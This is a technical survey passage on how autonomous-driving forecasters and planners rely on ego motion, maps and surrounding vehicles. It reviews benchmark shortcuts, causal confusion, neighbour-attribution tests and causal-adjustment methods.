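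Ben-Younes and colleagues did not score turns separately, although several Trajectron++ paths leave the road on a turn in one of their example scenes. In example scenes, they estimated that the map and neighbours contributed more to CAB's forecasts than to Trajectron++'s. That supports their explanation, but they examined too few scenes to determine how much of the overall gain came from the map.

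### Planners without cameras

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) gives a more striking example from planning research. It introduces AD-MLP, a small network that receives no information about the road or the traffic. Its input is 21 numbers that give the car's positions and headings at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a driving command. From these it computes the car's path for the next three seconds.

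AD-MLP had an average error of 0.29 m, against 0.37 m for VAD-Base and 1.03 m for UniAD, which both plan from camera images. Its collision rate was 0.19 per cent, between VAD-Base's 0.14 and UniAD's 0.31. The difference from VAD-Base comes to two or three samples out of 4,819. (Yasarla and colleagues reported 0.66 m for AD-MLP, probably because they averaged over the path differently. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a newer planning benchmark, notes that research groups had calculated the nuScenes scores inconsistently.)

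Zhai and colleagues also measured what each input contributed. With the past path alone, the error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49 m, adding velocity to 0.35 m, and adding the command to 0.29 m.

They attribute the result to the data. In nearly 70 per cent of the nuScenes training samples, the car's future heading is within 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, of straight ahead. The command also contains part of the answer, because Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set it to "turn left" whenever the recorded path moves more than 2 m to the left within three seconds. AD-MLP therefore had information about upcoming turns without a map, but it still did much worse on turns in the tests by Yasarla and colleagues.

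Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the past path given to AD-MLP came from a human driver, not from the planner's own driving. Their Ego-MLP drops the past path and uses only the car's velocity, acceleration, heading angle and driving command. They compared it with versions of UniAD and VAD-Base with and without "ego status" (measurements of the car's own motion). They also counted how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road, because the usual scores do not penalise this. The table gives averages over three seconds.

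| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
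| VAD-Base | blank images | yes | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

The camera planners matched Ego-MLP's error only when they also received ego status. VAD-Base was far more accurate with ego status and blank images than with working cameras and no ego status. Blanking the images raised the path error by only 0.09 m, but it raised collisions by 64 per cent and road-edge crossings by 50 per cent, so Li and colleagues understate the effect when they describe it as minor. The cameras were preventing some failures that the path error barely reflects.

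When they also gave their own camera planner the ego status, training converged much faster, and the features it drew from the images clustered around the car itself, often behind it. Without ego status, the features clustered in the area ahead. Both results are what one would expect if the motion information in ego status meant the planner had less need to learn about the road.

They also trained a camera planner without ego status to recognise the map as an additional task. Its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent on turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight driving. Only 13 per cent of the samples were turns, so the overall rate rose from 0.59 to 0.89 per cent, and a researcher looking only at that rate would have dropped the map task. However, the improvement on turns is only about nine samples, and the average path error on turns became slightly worse, rising from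 0.81 m to 0.89 m.

### Benchmarks that blind planners find harder

The NAVSIM benchmark, introduced in 2024, is partly a response to these findings. Its designers started from 120 hours of recorded driving and gave each planned path a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car is at fault in a collision (or 0.5 if it hits a static object), and DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The other terms measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A planner therefore cannot make up for leaving the road by matching the human path elsewhere.

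On the unfiltered recordings, a rule that keeps the current velocity and heading scored 79 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the human drivers. The designers then removed every scene where this rule scored above 80 per cent. They also removed scenes where the human path scored below 80 per cent, mostly to get rid of labelling errors. After this filtering, the rule's score fell to 22 per cent and the human score rose to 95 per cent. The remaining scenes contain a higher share of turns. The designers also took the driving command from the lane map instead of the recorded path, so it no longer reveals the path the driver took.

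On this benchmark, a blind planner that received velocity, acceleration and the command scored 65.6, while four planners with cameras or other sensors scored between 83.4 and 84.0. The blind planner stayed on the drivable area in 77 per cent of scenes and the others in 92 or 93 per cent. Part of this gap arises because the filter selects scenes where extrapolation fails. But the comparison shows that camera planners can use the scene when the test requires it. TransFuser, one of the four, lost only about two points when the designers removed its velocity and acceleration inputs.

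NAVSIM remains an imperfect test of whether a planner responds to the scene. It simulates four seconds of driving from a single decision, and the other vehicles do not react. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports results for a newer planner, DrivoR, which scored 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 without them. But a version driven from stored memories of the same places scored 91.1. The paper also cites the Bench2Drive team's report that AD-MLP fails in closed-loop driving, which the team attributes to a smaller share of straight driving in its data.

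Better perception also improves results on the newer benchmarks. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained three planners to match the internal features of a large pretrained vision model. On the second version of NAVSIM, their scores rose by an average of 7.9 points out of 100. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator the planners had not trained on, the average gain was 4.0 points. Matching a vision model with random weights lowered the NAVSIM scores of the two planners tested, so the gain depended on what the vision model had learned.

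Learned planners can still rely on the vehicle's own motion and neglect the scene, though. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained planners built on vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on nuPlan data that deliberately over-represented turns and other hard scenes. A planner trained without images, using only text about the car's motion and route, matched or beat the full version. Reducing the share of easy driving was therefore not enough to make these planners depend on the camera images. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) also lists reliance on ego status among the known shortcuts of learned planners.

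### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers had described a similar fault years earlier in imitation learning, where a network learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, trains the network to output the expert's action for each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the fault with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the light is on. This works well on the recordings, where the light and the braking go together, but fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the network brakes. If the dashboard is covered during training, the network has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead.

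This fault also involves a confounder, but a different one from the road layout. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the confounder is the previous situation together with the expert's previous action, which influences both what the network observes now and what the expert does now. Like the brake light, a past path shows what the driver has just been doing.

De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* as evidence from driving. Giving a network the car's past positions lowered its prediction error on recorded driving, measured as perplexity, from 0.989 to 0.834. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance that the network without past positions did, and it needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. The results varied widely between runs, but this pattern is typical of causal confusion, in which extra information improves the open-loop score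 and makes the driving worse.

Their proposed solution trains one network to work with any subset of its inputs. It then tests different subsets, either by letting the network act or by asking an expert, and keeps the one that performs best. This worked on two simple control tasks and, when the network acted, on video games such as Pong, but they did not test it on driving.

Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found this fault in a network that drove a simulated car. A car waiting at a red light nearly always stays still in the next moment, so the network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and had trouble starting again. They call this the inertia problem. To reduce it, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual cues such as traffic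 lights and free space. They warn that collecting more data can make driving worse if examples of common behaviour increase faster than the variety of situations.

According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), the most common form of causal confusion is a "copycat" policy, which repeats its own previous action. Developers of later planners have tried to prevent this by hiding inputs during training. For example, PlanTF and PLUTO hide the car's own motion or remove the vehicle in front in some training examples (Guo, Chen and colleagues, *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners*, 2026).

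Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites one work that attributes the fault not to causal confusion but to feedback, in which a policy's own actions lead it into situations missing from the recordings. The 2026 paper adds that nobody has shown that a fix for one form of the fault works on another.

The parallel is closer for planners than for forecasters. A planner's output moves the car and so changes the history it receives next, which means an action copied from that history can be copied again at the next step. A forecast doesn't change how another driver's car moves. Past motion is also a real cause of future motion, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second can't stop within a second. A forecaster is therefore right to rely on the history, but it fails to combine that history with the map.

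### Oversampling curves in 2016

Engineers were correcting a bias towards driving straight before this debate began. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a network at NVIDIA to steer from a single front camera, using about 72 hours of driving data. They kept only frames in which the driver stayed in a lane, and included a higher proportion of frames from curves "to remove a bias towards driving straight". They do not give the proportion or compare the result with a network trained without the extra curves.

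The car steered itself for about 98 per cent of a typical drive in New Jersey. That figure excludes lane changes and turns from one road to another, so it covers bends in the road but not turns at junctions.

The NVIDIA team's network received one image at a time, without the vehicle's speed or past path, so it couldn't extrapolate past motion. The bias the team corrected must therefore have come from the mix of frames in the training data. In a predictor that does receive past motion, extra turns could help either by making turns less rare or by adding cases in which past motion is misleading. We can't tell from a gain after oversampling turns whether the predictor had seen too few turns or had relied too much on past motion.

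## What tests show about how models use the map and surrounding vehicles

Some researchers think that predictors rely too heavily on the scene, and others think they barely use it. Researchers can test how much forecasts depend on an input in two ways. They can train a second model without the input, as Ben-Younes and colleagues did with their blind forecasters, to see how much the input improves the forecasts. Or they can train one model with every input and then remove one, to see how much the model relies on it. In the second test, the model may also do badly simply because its training data had no scenes with that input missing.

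The first kind of test has already shown that the lane map matters more on turns, where CRAT-Pred, which uses no map, fell further behind than on straight paths. Most tests of the second kind are about traffic, and few report turns separately.

### How much the neighbours contribute

When several inputs work together, the effect of removing one depends on which others are present. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members, deals with this by averaging. For a predictor, the members are the inputs and the winnings are the accuracy they bring:

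$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Here N is the set of all n inputs, and v(S) is the accuracy with only the inputs in S. The bracket is the change in accuracy from adding input i to S, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Elsewhere, S means the road map.

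Suppose a forecast is wrong by 10 m with no inputs, 2 m with the target's history, 8 m with one neighbour and 1 m with both. Adding the history removes 8 m of error if it comes first and 7 m if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.5 m. Adding the neighbour removes 2 m if it comes first and 1 m if it comes second, so its value is 1.5 m. The two values add up to 9 m, the whole improvement.

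Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) applied this method to trajectory predictors in *You Mostly Walk Alone*. They removed the history by replacing it with the path of someone standing still, and removed a neighbour by cutting its link to the target inside the network. They then averaged the Shapley value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene over the dataset.

On nuScenes and two pedestrian benchmarks, the predicted road user's own history accounted for nearly all of the accuracy, and even the most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing. A random road user added from another time or another scene contributed about as much as the real neighbours. The table gives minADE and minFDE, in each dataset's own units, for the same trained models with and without neighbours. "Variant" is a version of Trajectron++ with a separate link for each neighbour.

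| Model and data | With neighbours | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.49 / 0.77 | 0.49 / 0.77 |
| Variant, nuScenes | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.44 |
| Trajectron++, pedestrians (ETH and UCY) | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.31 / 0.52 |
| Trajectron++, basketball | 4.86 / 5.31 | 6.62 / 8.98 |
| Variant, basketball | 4.78 / 5.22 | 7.49 / 11.18 |

In the basketball data, which track players and the ball in NBA games, removing the neighbours more than doubled the variant's endpoint error. The networks can therefore learn to use neighbours when this improves their predictions, but the driving data apparently contained too few cases where it did.

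Makansi and colleagues point out that a Shapley value near zero doesn't show that neighbours have no effect on a driver, because the model may have failed to learn the effect. Their method also doesn't measure the map's contribution, and it averages over all road users. A near-zero average could therefore still include exceptions, such as a driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic.

### Removing vehicles that make no difference to the driver

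A model can also depend on vehicles that should not matter. Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Agents*, using Waymo's validation recordings. Five people watched each 20-second clip and marked every road user whose presence would influence the driver of the recording car. A road user counted as relevant if at least one person marked it, and on average only 13 per cent of road users were relevant.

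The researchers then deleted road users from the input and forecast the recording car's path again. A plain average of the errors hides much of the effect, because deletion makes some forecasts better and others worse. If one error rises from 0.4 m to 0.6 m and another falls from 0.4 m to 0.2 m, the average stays the same. They therefore averaged the size of the change in each case:

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\text{minADE}_i^{\text{after}} - \text{minADE}_i^{\text{before}}\big|$$

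The table shows what happened when they deleted every irrelevant road user, in metres.

| Model | minADE before | minADE after | Average size of change | Relative to error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 38% |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 27% |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 26% |

Removing irrelevant road users raised the average error by only 3 to 6 per cent, but the error in a typical case changed, up or down, by about a quarter or more of its usual size. Most forecasts changed by less than 0.1 m, but a few changed by more than a metre, and some by up to 8 m. MultiPath++ did better in 43 per cent of cases after the removal.

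These models did respond more to relevant road users than to irrelevant ones. Across six models, deleting the relevant ones changed the error by 0.145 m on average, while deleting the same number of irrelevant ones changed it by 0.051 m. Deleting all the irrelevant ones changed it more, by 0.131 m, partly because there are so many of them.

Roelofs and colleagues give one possible reason for the changes, which is that an almost empty street is an unusual scene. The labels are also imperfect. In a queue of five cars, the labellers were only expected to mark the one directly ahead, although the first car's braking could affect the driver through the others.

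The examples on turns are more informative than the averages. In one scene the recording car turned right, and SceneTransformer forecast the turn correctly, but after the irrelevant road users were deleted, all its predicted paths missed the turn. In another, deletion made MultiPath++ forecast right turns in the middle of a straight road. In a third, deletion restored the correct path straight ahead but also produced a right turn much wider than people drive.

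Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the models were inferring where the road is from other vehicles instead of from the lane map. Stationary cars on a side street, for example, show where the street is. If this explanation is right, the models rely too much on surrounding vehicles and too little on the map. The evidence is a handful of scenes that the researchers picked from those with the largest changes, so it shows that the fault exists but not how common it is on turns.

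Waymo's mean average precision gives half its weight to turns and U-turns, so it offers a rough check on whether removing the irrelevant road users worsened predictions more for turns than for other driving. It fell by 5 per cent for MultiPath++, 6 per cent for SceneTransformer and 1 per cent for Wayformer. These falls are about the same size as the rises in minADE or smaller, so they give no sign that predictions worsened more for turns.

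More training data reduced the sensitivity. A version of MultiPath++ trained to forecast every road user had an average change of 0.448 m with a tenth of the data and 0.226 m with all of it. Randomly deleting some stationary road users during training reduced the change further, from 0.226 m to 0.183 m, and reduced the forecast error from 0.900 m to 0.819 m. Deleting road users whether or not they were moving reduced the change less and made the forecasts worse.

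### Neighbours that make a forecast worse

Jost and colleagues combined the two approaches by computing a Shapley value for each neighbour in newer predictors. They call neighbours that improve the forecast "Super Agents" and those that worsen it "Confounding Agents". The second name is misleading because a neighbour can worsen a forecast without being a confounder in the causal sense.

They then gave each model its neighbours in order, starting with the most helpful. For QEANet, a predictor trained on nuScenes, the error fell as the first few neighbours were added and rose as the rest were added. The table gives minADE in metres for five models with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones and with none. The first two models ran on nuScenes and the others on Waymo. BeTop forecasts two road users together, and both stayed in the scene throughout.

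| Model | All neighbours | Helpful only | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.203 | 1.106 | 1.317 |
| LAformer | 1.604 | 1.560 | 1.913 |
| MTR | 0.700 | 0.695 | 0.893 |
| EDA | 0.673 | 0.667 | 0.841 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 0.912 | 1.221 |

All five models did better with surrounding vehicles in the input than without them, by 9 per cent for QEANet and by 16 to 22 per cent for the others. So these newer models, at least, do use surrounding vehicles, contrary to the idea that predictors ignore them. The test may overstate how much this information helps, because all five models were trained with it, and a model trained without it might do better when it is missing.

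Harmful neighbours offset nearly half of the improvement QEANet got from helpful ones. Jost and colleagues write that the two effects almost cancel out. That description fits QEANet's likelihood loss better than its distance error, and it does not fit MTR or EDA, for which deleting the harmful neighbours improved minADE by less than 1 per cent.

The "helpful only" column also overstates what a better model could achieve, because Jost and colleagues chose the helpful neighbours after the event, using the recorded path. Suppose a neighbour carries no information and shifts the forecast half a metre to the left or right at random. In some scenes the shift will happen to bring the forecast closer to the recorded path, and the neighbour will count as helpful. Keeping it in only those scenes lowers the average error, although there was nothing to learn from it.

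More worryingly, the way QEANet used surrounding traffic depended largely on accidents of training. When one trained model was run five times with different random numbers, the results mostly agreed on whether a neighbour helped. When five copies with the same design and data were trained from different random starting points, agreement between their results was close to chance. If each result were a coin toss, all five would match for only about 6 per cent of neighbours. Harmful neighbours also worsened predictions much less on the scenes QEANet had trained on than on new ones, which suggests that it had memorised details of the traffic.

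Jost and colleagues compared whether each neighbour helped MTR's predictions with the relevance labels from Roelofs and colleagues. Neighbours that people had labelled relevant were only slightly more likely than chance to help, and those labelled irrelevant were no different from chance. Jost and colleagues conclude that MTR does not prioritise the neighbours that matter.

Their own deletion test was more favourable to the models. Deleting the relevant road users changed MTR's error by 62 per cent, while deleting the irrelevant ones changed it by 13 per cent. For EDA, the figures were 73 and 17 per cent. Both models respond more to relevant road users, though this doesn't reliably improve their forecasts.

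None of these results separates turns from other driving. But if a model's use of traffic varies this much between training runs, a comparison of two models on a few hundred turns needs several runs of each to tell whether a small difference is more than variation between runs.

### Attempts to make models more selective

Jost and colleagues tried to filter the traffic with a conditional information bottleneck. It sits after the encoder and compresses the traffic T into a smaller representation Z, using the loss

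$$L = -I(Y; Z \mid X) + \beta\, I(T; Z \mid X)$$

The first term rewards Z for information that improves the forecast of the future path Y beyond what the history X provides. The second penalises Z for all the information it keeps about the traffic, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

| Model | minADE without bottleneck | minADE with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| QEANet | 1.203 | 1.191 |
| LAformer | 1.604 | 1.627 |
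| MTR | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| EDA | 0.654 | 0.640 |
| BeTop | 0.988 | 1.018 |

With the bottleneck, three models improved by 1 to 2 per cent and two got worse. (MTR and EDA have lower errors here than in the previous table because that one covers only scenes with at most 24 road users.) Sensitivity to irrelevant vehicles fell slightly, from 13 to 12 per cent for MTR and from 17 to 15 per cent for EDA. Copies of MTR trained from different starting points still differed in which neighbours helped their predictions. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the bottleneck does not make a model learn to tell relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones.

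CRiTIC, which Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues (2024), in *Curb Your Attention*, built on MTR, makes the choice of neighbours explicit:

1. It encodes each road user separately, together with the map around it.
2. A second network, the causal discovery network, estimates for every ordered pair of road users whether the first influences the second.
3. A penalty pushes most of these estimates towards "no", so the network has to choose a few links.
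4. As an extra training task, the network hides parts of some road users' vectors and reconstructs them from the road users linked to them.
5. The forecasting network multiplies its attention weights by the links. During training it also replaces what it would have learned from unlinked road users with random noise.

The definition of "influence" comes from the economist Clive Granger. One series of observations Granger-causes a second if the first's past improves forecasts of the second beyond what the second's own past provides. This tests usefulness for prediction and matches real causation only under strict conditions, which Makansi and colleagues list. One condition is that the data leave out no common cause. If two drivers start moving because the same light turned green and the model has no data on the light, the car that moves first will appear to influence the other.

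Because the links are explicit, the user can decide after training how many to keep. The table shows the results of repeating the test that removes all irrelevant road users, using models trained only to forecast the recording car.

| Model | Share of links kept | minADE before | Average size of change | Relative to error before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | all | 0.339 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| CRiTIC | 20% | 0.362 | 0.058 | 16.0% |
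| CRiTIC | 4% | 0.389 | 0.039 | 9.9% |

With 4 per cent of the links, the relative change was less than half of MTR's, but the forecasts were 15 per cent less accurate to begin with. As Ahmadi and colleagues point out, a model that ignored all traffic would pass this test perfectly, so a robustness score means little without an accuracy score. On Waymo's ordinary benchmark, CRiTIC and MTR were almost equal, with a minADE of 0.603 m against 0.605 m and a mean average precision of 0.417 against 0.413. Filtering the neighbours therefore made little difference to a score in which turns weigh heavily.

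CRiTIC remained more robust than MTR even when Ahmadi and colleagues kept every link, so its advantage must come partly from its training and not only from the links it selects.

CRiTIC and MTR were also trained on some locations and tested on others, using INTERACTION, a dataset recorded at 11 locations. CRiTIC's average error rose from 0.19 m in the training locations to 0.39 m in new ones, and MTR's rose from 0.14 m to 0.42 m. CRiTIC's error rose less mainly because it was already 0.05 m higher than MTR's in the training locations, while in new ones it was 0.03 m lower. Both models had an endpoint error of 1.07 m in new locations.

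CRiTIC filters only the links between road users, and Ahmadi and colleagues leave links between road users and the map to future work. The method could therefore correct a forecast that follows the wrong neighbour into a junction, but it has no direct way to correct one that neglects the car's own lane.

CaDeT covers both, because its graph of the scene contains lanes as well as road users. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues give every element two attention weights, one for the causal part of the scene and one for the spurious part. Both come from the same matching score with opposite signs, so an element that weighs heavily in one part weighs little in the other. CaDeT then varies the spurious part, P_S, using values s drawn from the spread of its features, and trains on

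$$\min\; \mathbb{E}[L] + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_s\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid do(P_S = s)]\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary forecasting error L. The second term grows when that error depends on which version of the spurious part the network received, so the network learns to forecast equally well whatever the spurious part contains.

CaDeT has no labels showing which elements are spurious, and the correct answer depends on the manoeuvre. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle approaching in the opposite lane is spurious for a driver being passed by another car. For a driver about to turn left across that lane, the same vehicle determines when the turn can begin. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report better robustness to several kinds of disturbance on two large driving datasets, but such robustness is not the same as picking out the right vehicle at a junction.

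### Driving from memories of the road

Removing all the cameras from a planner takes away the road layout and the traffic together. Löwens and colleagues separated them by giving a planner the layout from earlier drives. Their starting point was DrivoR, which condenses its camera images into 64 vectors and plans from those. They changed it as follows:

1. They ran DrivoR's image network over the training drives and stored the vectors with the position and heading of the car.
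2. For each test scene, they looked up to ten stored drives that had passed within 20 m.
3. A small network compressed each memory to eight vectors and added where the car had been relative to its present position.
4. They trained the planner further on these memories, in place of the live camera images.

The resulting planner, MemoryDrivoR, has information about the road and perhaps how crowded it usually is, but not about which vehicles are there now. Most of its memories come from drives weeks earlier or later. To check what the compression retains, Löwens and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct the map and the road users from the compressed data. Compression barely changed average precision for the map, which went from 49.7 to 49.1 per cent, but reduced it for road users from 10.9 to 7.9 per cent.

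The table gives scores on four benchmarks. Every version also receives the car's own motion and a driving command. (On Bench2Drive the motion is only its speed.)

| Additional input | NAVSIM, version 1 | NAVSIM, version 2 | Bench2Drive | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 36.4 |
| Memories | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
| HD map | 86.6 | 40.8 | not given | not given |
| None of these | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 29.1 |

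On NAVSIM, memories closed about nine tenths of the performance gap between a planner with no view of the scene and one with cameras, while an HD map (a detailed lane map) closed about two thirds. Löwens and colleagues suggest that memories contain information that the map lacks, such as typical congestion. The memories also had an advantage because they came in the format that DrivoR already used.

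Much of the gain came from staying on the road. The planner stayed within the drivable area in 86 per cent of NAVSIM scenes without any scene input, 98.5 per cent with memories and 98.9 per cent with cameras. This planner therefore relies heavily on the road layout, which is evidence against the view that learned planners hardly use the road ahead. NAVSIM tests this better than most benchmarks because its designers filtered out the easiest scenes.

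A high NAVSIM score is much weaker evidence that a planner responds to the vehicles around it, because the test lasts four seconds and the car's initial speed and acceleration often show that the human driver had already begun to brake. MemoryDrivoR also drove more cautiously where traffic was likely, which lowered its progress score but avoided collisions.

Bench2Drive removes both advantages. Each route begins with the car standing still, and those that MemoryDrivoR completed took 79 seconds on average. MemoryDrivoR scored little more than half as much there as the planner with cameras. HUGSIM's scenes also last longer than NAVSIM's, but they come from 12 mostly straight routes, and the loss there was small. Löwens and colleagues also ran safety tests with extra vehicles inserted in a fourth simulator, RealEngine. MemoryDrivoR scored 28.1, worse than both the planner with neither cameras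 nor memories (39.2) and the one with cameras (53.8).

Bench2Drive comes closest to a result on turns, because Löwens and colleagues grouped its routes by the kind of interaction. On the 30 routes involving junctions without signals and conflicts between turning vehicles, the planner with cameras completed 7 and MemoryDrivoR completed 1. On the 45 routes involving junctions with signals or other traffic control, they completed 12 and 2. Knowing the layout was therefore far from enough to cross a junction safely. However, the groups mix turns with straight crossings, and the camera planner also failed most of these routes.

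A planner might also score well by memorising the test streets during training. To check, Löwens and colleagues removed every Pittsburgh drive from DrivoR's training data and tested the camera version on Pittsburgh scenes from the second version of NAVSIM. It scored 42.7, compared with 39.0 when the training data included Pittsburgh. On Bench2Drive, removing two towns from the training data barely changed the driving score on those towns, which was 61.2 without them and 61.0 with them. Memorised streets are therefore unlikely to explain DrivoR's scores. The training data still contained other cities and towns, so these tests are weak evidence of how DrivoR would perform in places with very different junctions or driving habits.

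### Which vehicles change a planner's path

Guo and colleagues audited a planner one road user at a time and used physics, not human labels, to decide which should matter. They took SparseDrive as it was, without retraining it, and ran it on 81 moments from nuScenes. For each road user it detected, they blanked that road user's vector and measured how far the planned path moved, as a proportion of the original plan. They then computed a plausibility score,

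$$\rho = c \cdot \max(\pi, \tau) \cdot \omega$$

where c is the detector's confidence, π measures how far the road user overlaps the corridor the car will drive through, τ rises as the time to a collision falls, and ω is a weight for the type of road user. A parked car well to the side scores close to zero.

Road users with a high plausibility score changed the plan by 0.046 on average, and those with a low score by 0.005, a ratio of 9.5. SparseDrive's plans therefore depended mostly on vehicles that could affect the car. But the most influential low-scoring road user at each moment changed the plan by 0.048 on average, about as much as a typical high-scoring one. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model occasionally relies heavily on irrelevant vehicles.

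That comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each moment had about forty implausible road users and fewer than one highly plausible one, and the largest of forty mostly small effects will often be large by chance. A fairer comparison would measure how often an implausible road user moved the plan more than any plausible one in the same scene.

Guo and colleagues then blanked the road users whose strong influence was implausible. SparseDrive's average error rose from 0.89 m to 0.96 m. They describe this as hardly any change and as proof that distance errors cannot detect this kind of reliance. But the 8 per cent rise is larger than many of the differences by which researchers rank planners. Because the error rose instead of falling, some of the blanked road users may also have carried useful information.

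Guo and colleagues tested the method on 400 simple artificial scenes, using a planner they had written to brake for irrelevant objects such as roadside mailboxes, so they knew which dependencies were false. Their score found 89 per cent of the false dependencies, and 95 per cent of its flags were correct. Ranking objects by influence alone found 92 per cent, but only 34 per cent of its flags were correct. Because the researchers built in the faults themselves, the test shows that the score can detect faults of this kind, but not how common they are in real planners.

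The plausibility score could be least reliable on turns. On nuScenes, Guo and colleagues computed it from a road user's sideways offset, distance ahead and velocity, with a lane extending 2 m either side of the car's centre line. A vehicle stopped on the street that the car is about to turn into is well outside a straight lane and isn't closing in, so it could be scored as irrelevant even though the car has to stop behind it.

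## Whether a forecast needs correcting for confounding at all

Information about the road layout took MemoryDrivoR most of the way to the NAVSIM score of a planner with cameras. Backdoor adjustment averages over road layouts instead, because the layout confounds past and future motion. An obvious objection is that a forecaster has no reason to average over something it can see:

1. The model receives the map. *Beyond Patterns*, which adjusts for the map, describes it as "relatively fixed and observable".
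2. A forecaster needs the probability of each future path for this vehicle on this road. Leaving the traffic aside, that is P(Y | X, S).
3. Backdoor adjustment gives P(Y | do(X)), an average over all the kinds of road in the data.
4. The adjustment therefore replaces the quantity the forecaster needs with a different one.

*Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) explains that P(Y | do(X = x)) describes the outcomes if somebody set X to x, not the outcomes in cases where X happened to equal x. A forecaster observes the past speed of another driver's car but doesn't set it, so the forecast needs the ordinary conditional probability of the car's future path, given its past speed and the road.

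### A slowing vehicle on two kinds of road

Suppose that junctions make up 10 per cent of the recordings. Vehicles slow down at 50 per cent of junctions and on 10 per cent of plain roads. A slowing vehicle turns with probability 0.6 at a junction and 0.02 elsewhere. In 10,000 recordings, that gives these counts:

| Road | Vehicles | Slowing | Slowing, then turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 1,000 | 500 | 300 |
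| Plain road | 9,000 | 900 | 18 |

The table compares four ways to forecast whether a slowing vehicle will turn. The last column gives the likelihood loss, averaged over all 1,400 slowing vehicles.

| Forecast | At a junction | On a plain road | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the map, P(turn given slowing, S) | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Without the map, P(turn given slowing) | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.54 |
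| Adjusted, P(turn given do(slowing)) | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.64 |
| Adjusted, with equal weights | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.55 |

The adjusted forecast is worse than one made without any map. Slowing down is a sign of a junction, since 36 per cent of slowing vehicles are at a junction, compared with 10 per cent of all vehicles. The adjustment discards this information, which the forecast without the map still uses.

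Even a researcher who wanted the causal effect of slowing at a junction would not need the average. Holding S fixed blocks the backdoor path X ← S → Y, so if the road layout is the only confounder,

$$P(Y \mid do(X), S) = P(Y \mid X, S)$$

A network that receives the map and learns from it properly already corrects for confounding. The objection applies fully to the formula, but only partly to the network in *Beyond Patterns*, which still gets information about the real road from its top-down image.

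### When a self-driving car does need do(X)

A forecast does need correcting for confounding when a planner uses it to predict how other drivers will react to its own plan, because the planner chooses that plan. *Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) studies predictors that receive the self-driving car's planned path and forecast other drivers' paths from it. Developers train these predictors on recordings, where a driver who accelerates into a junction has often done so because the other car was giving way. The predictor learns that acceleration and yielding go together, so it predicts that other drivers will yield whenever the planner proposes to accelerate.

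In one simulation, two cars head for the same point, each 15 m away. The human drives at 8 m/s and the robot at 5 m/s, so the robot would normally yield, but it plans to accelerate to 10 m/s. According to the probabilities conditioned on this plan, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the robot carried out the plan in the simulator, some human drivers did not yield, and those who did braked later than forecast.

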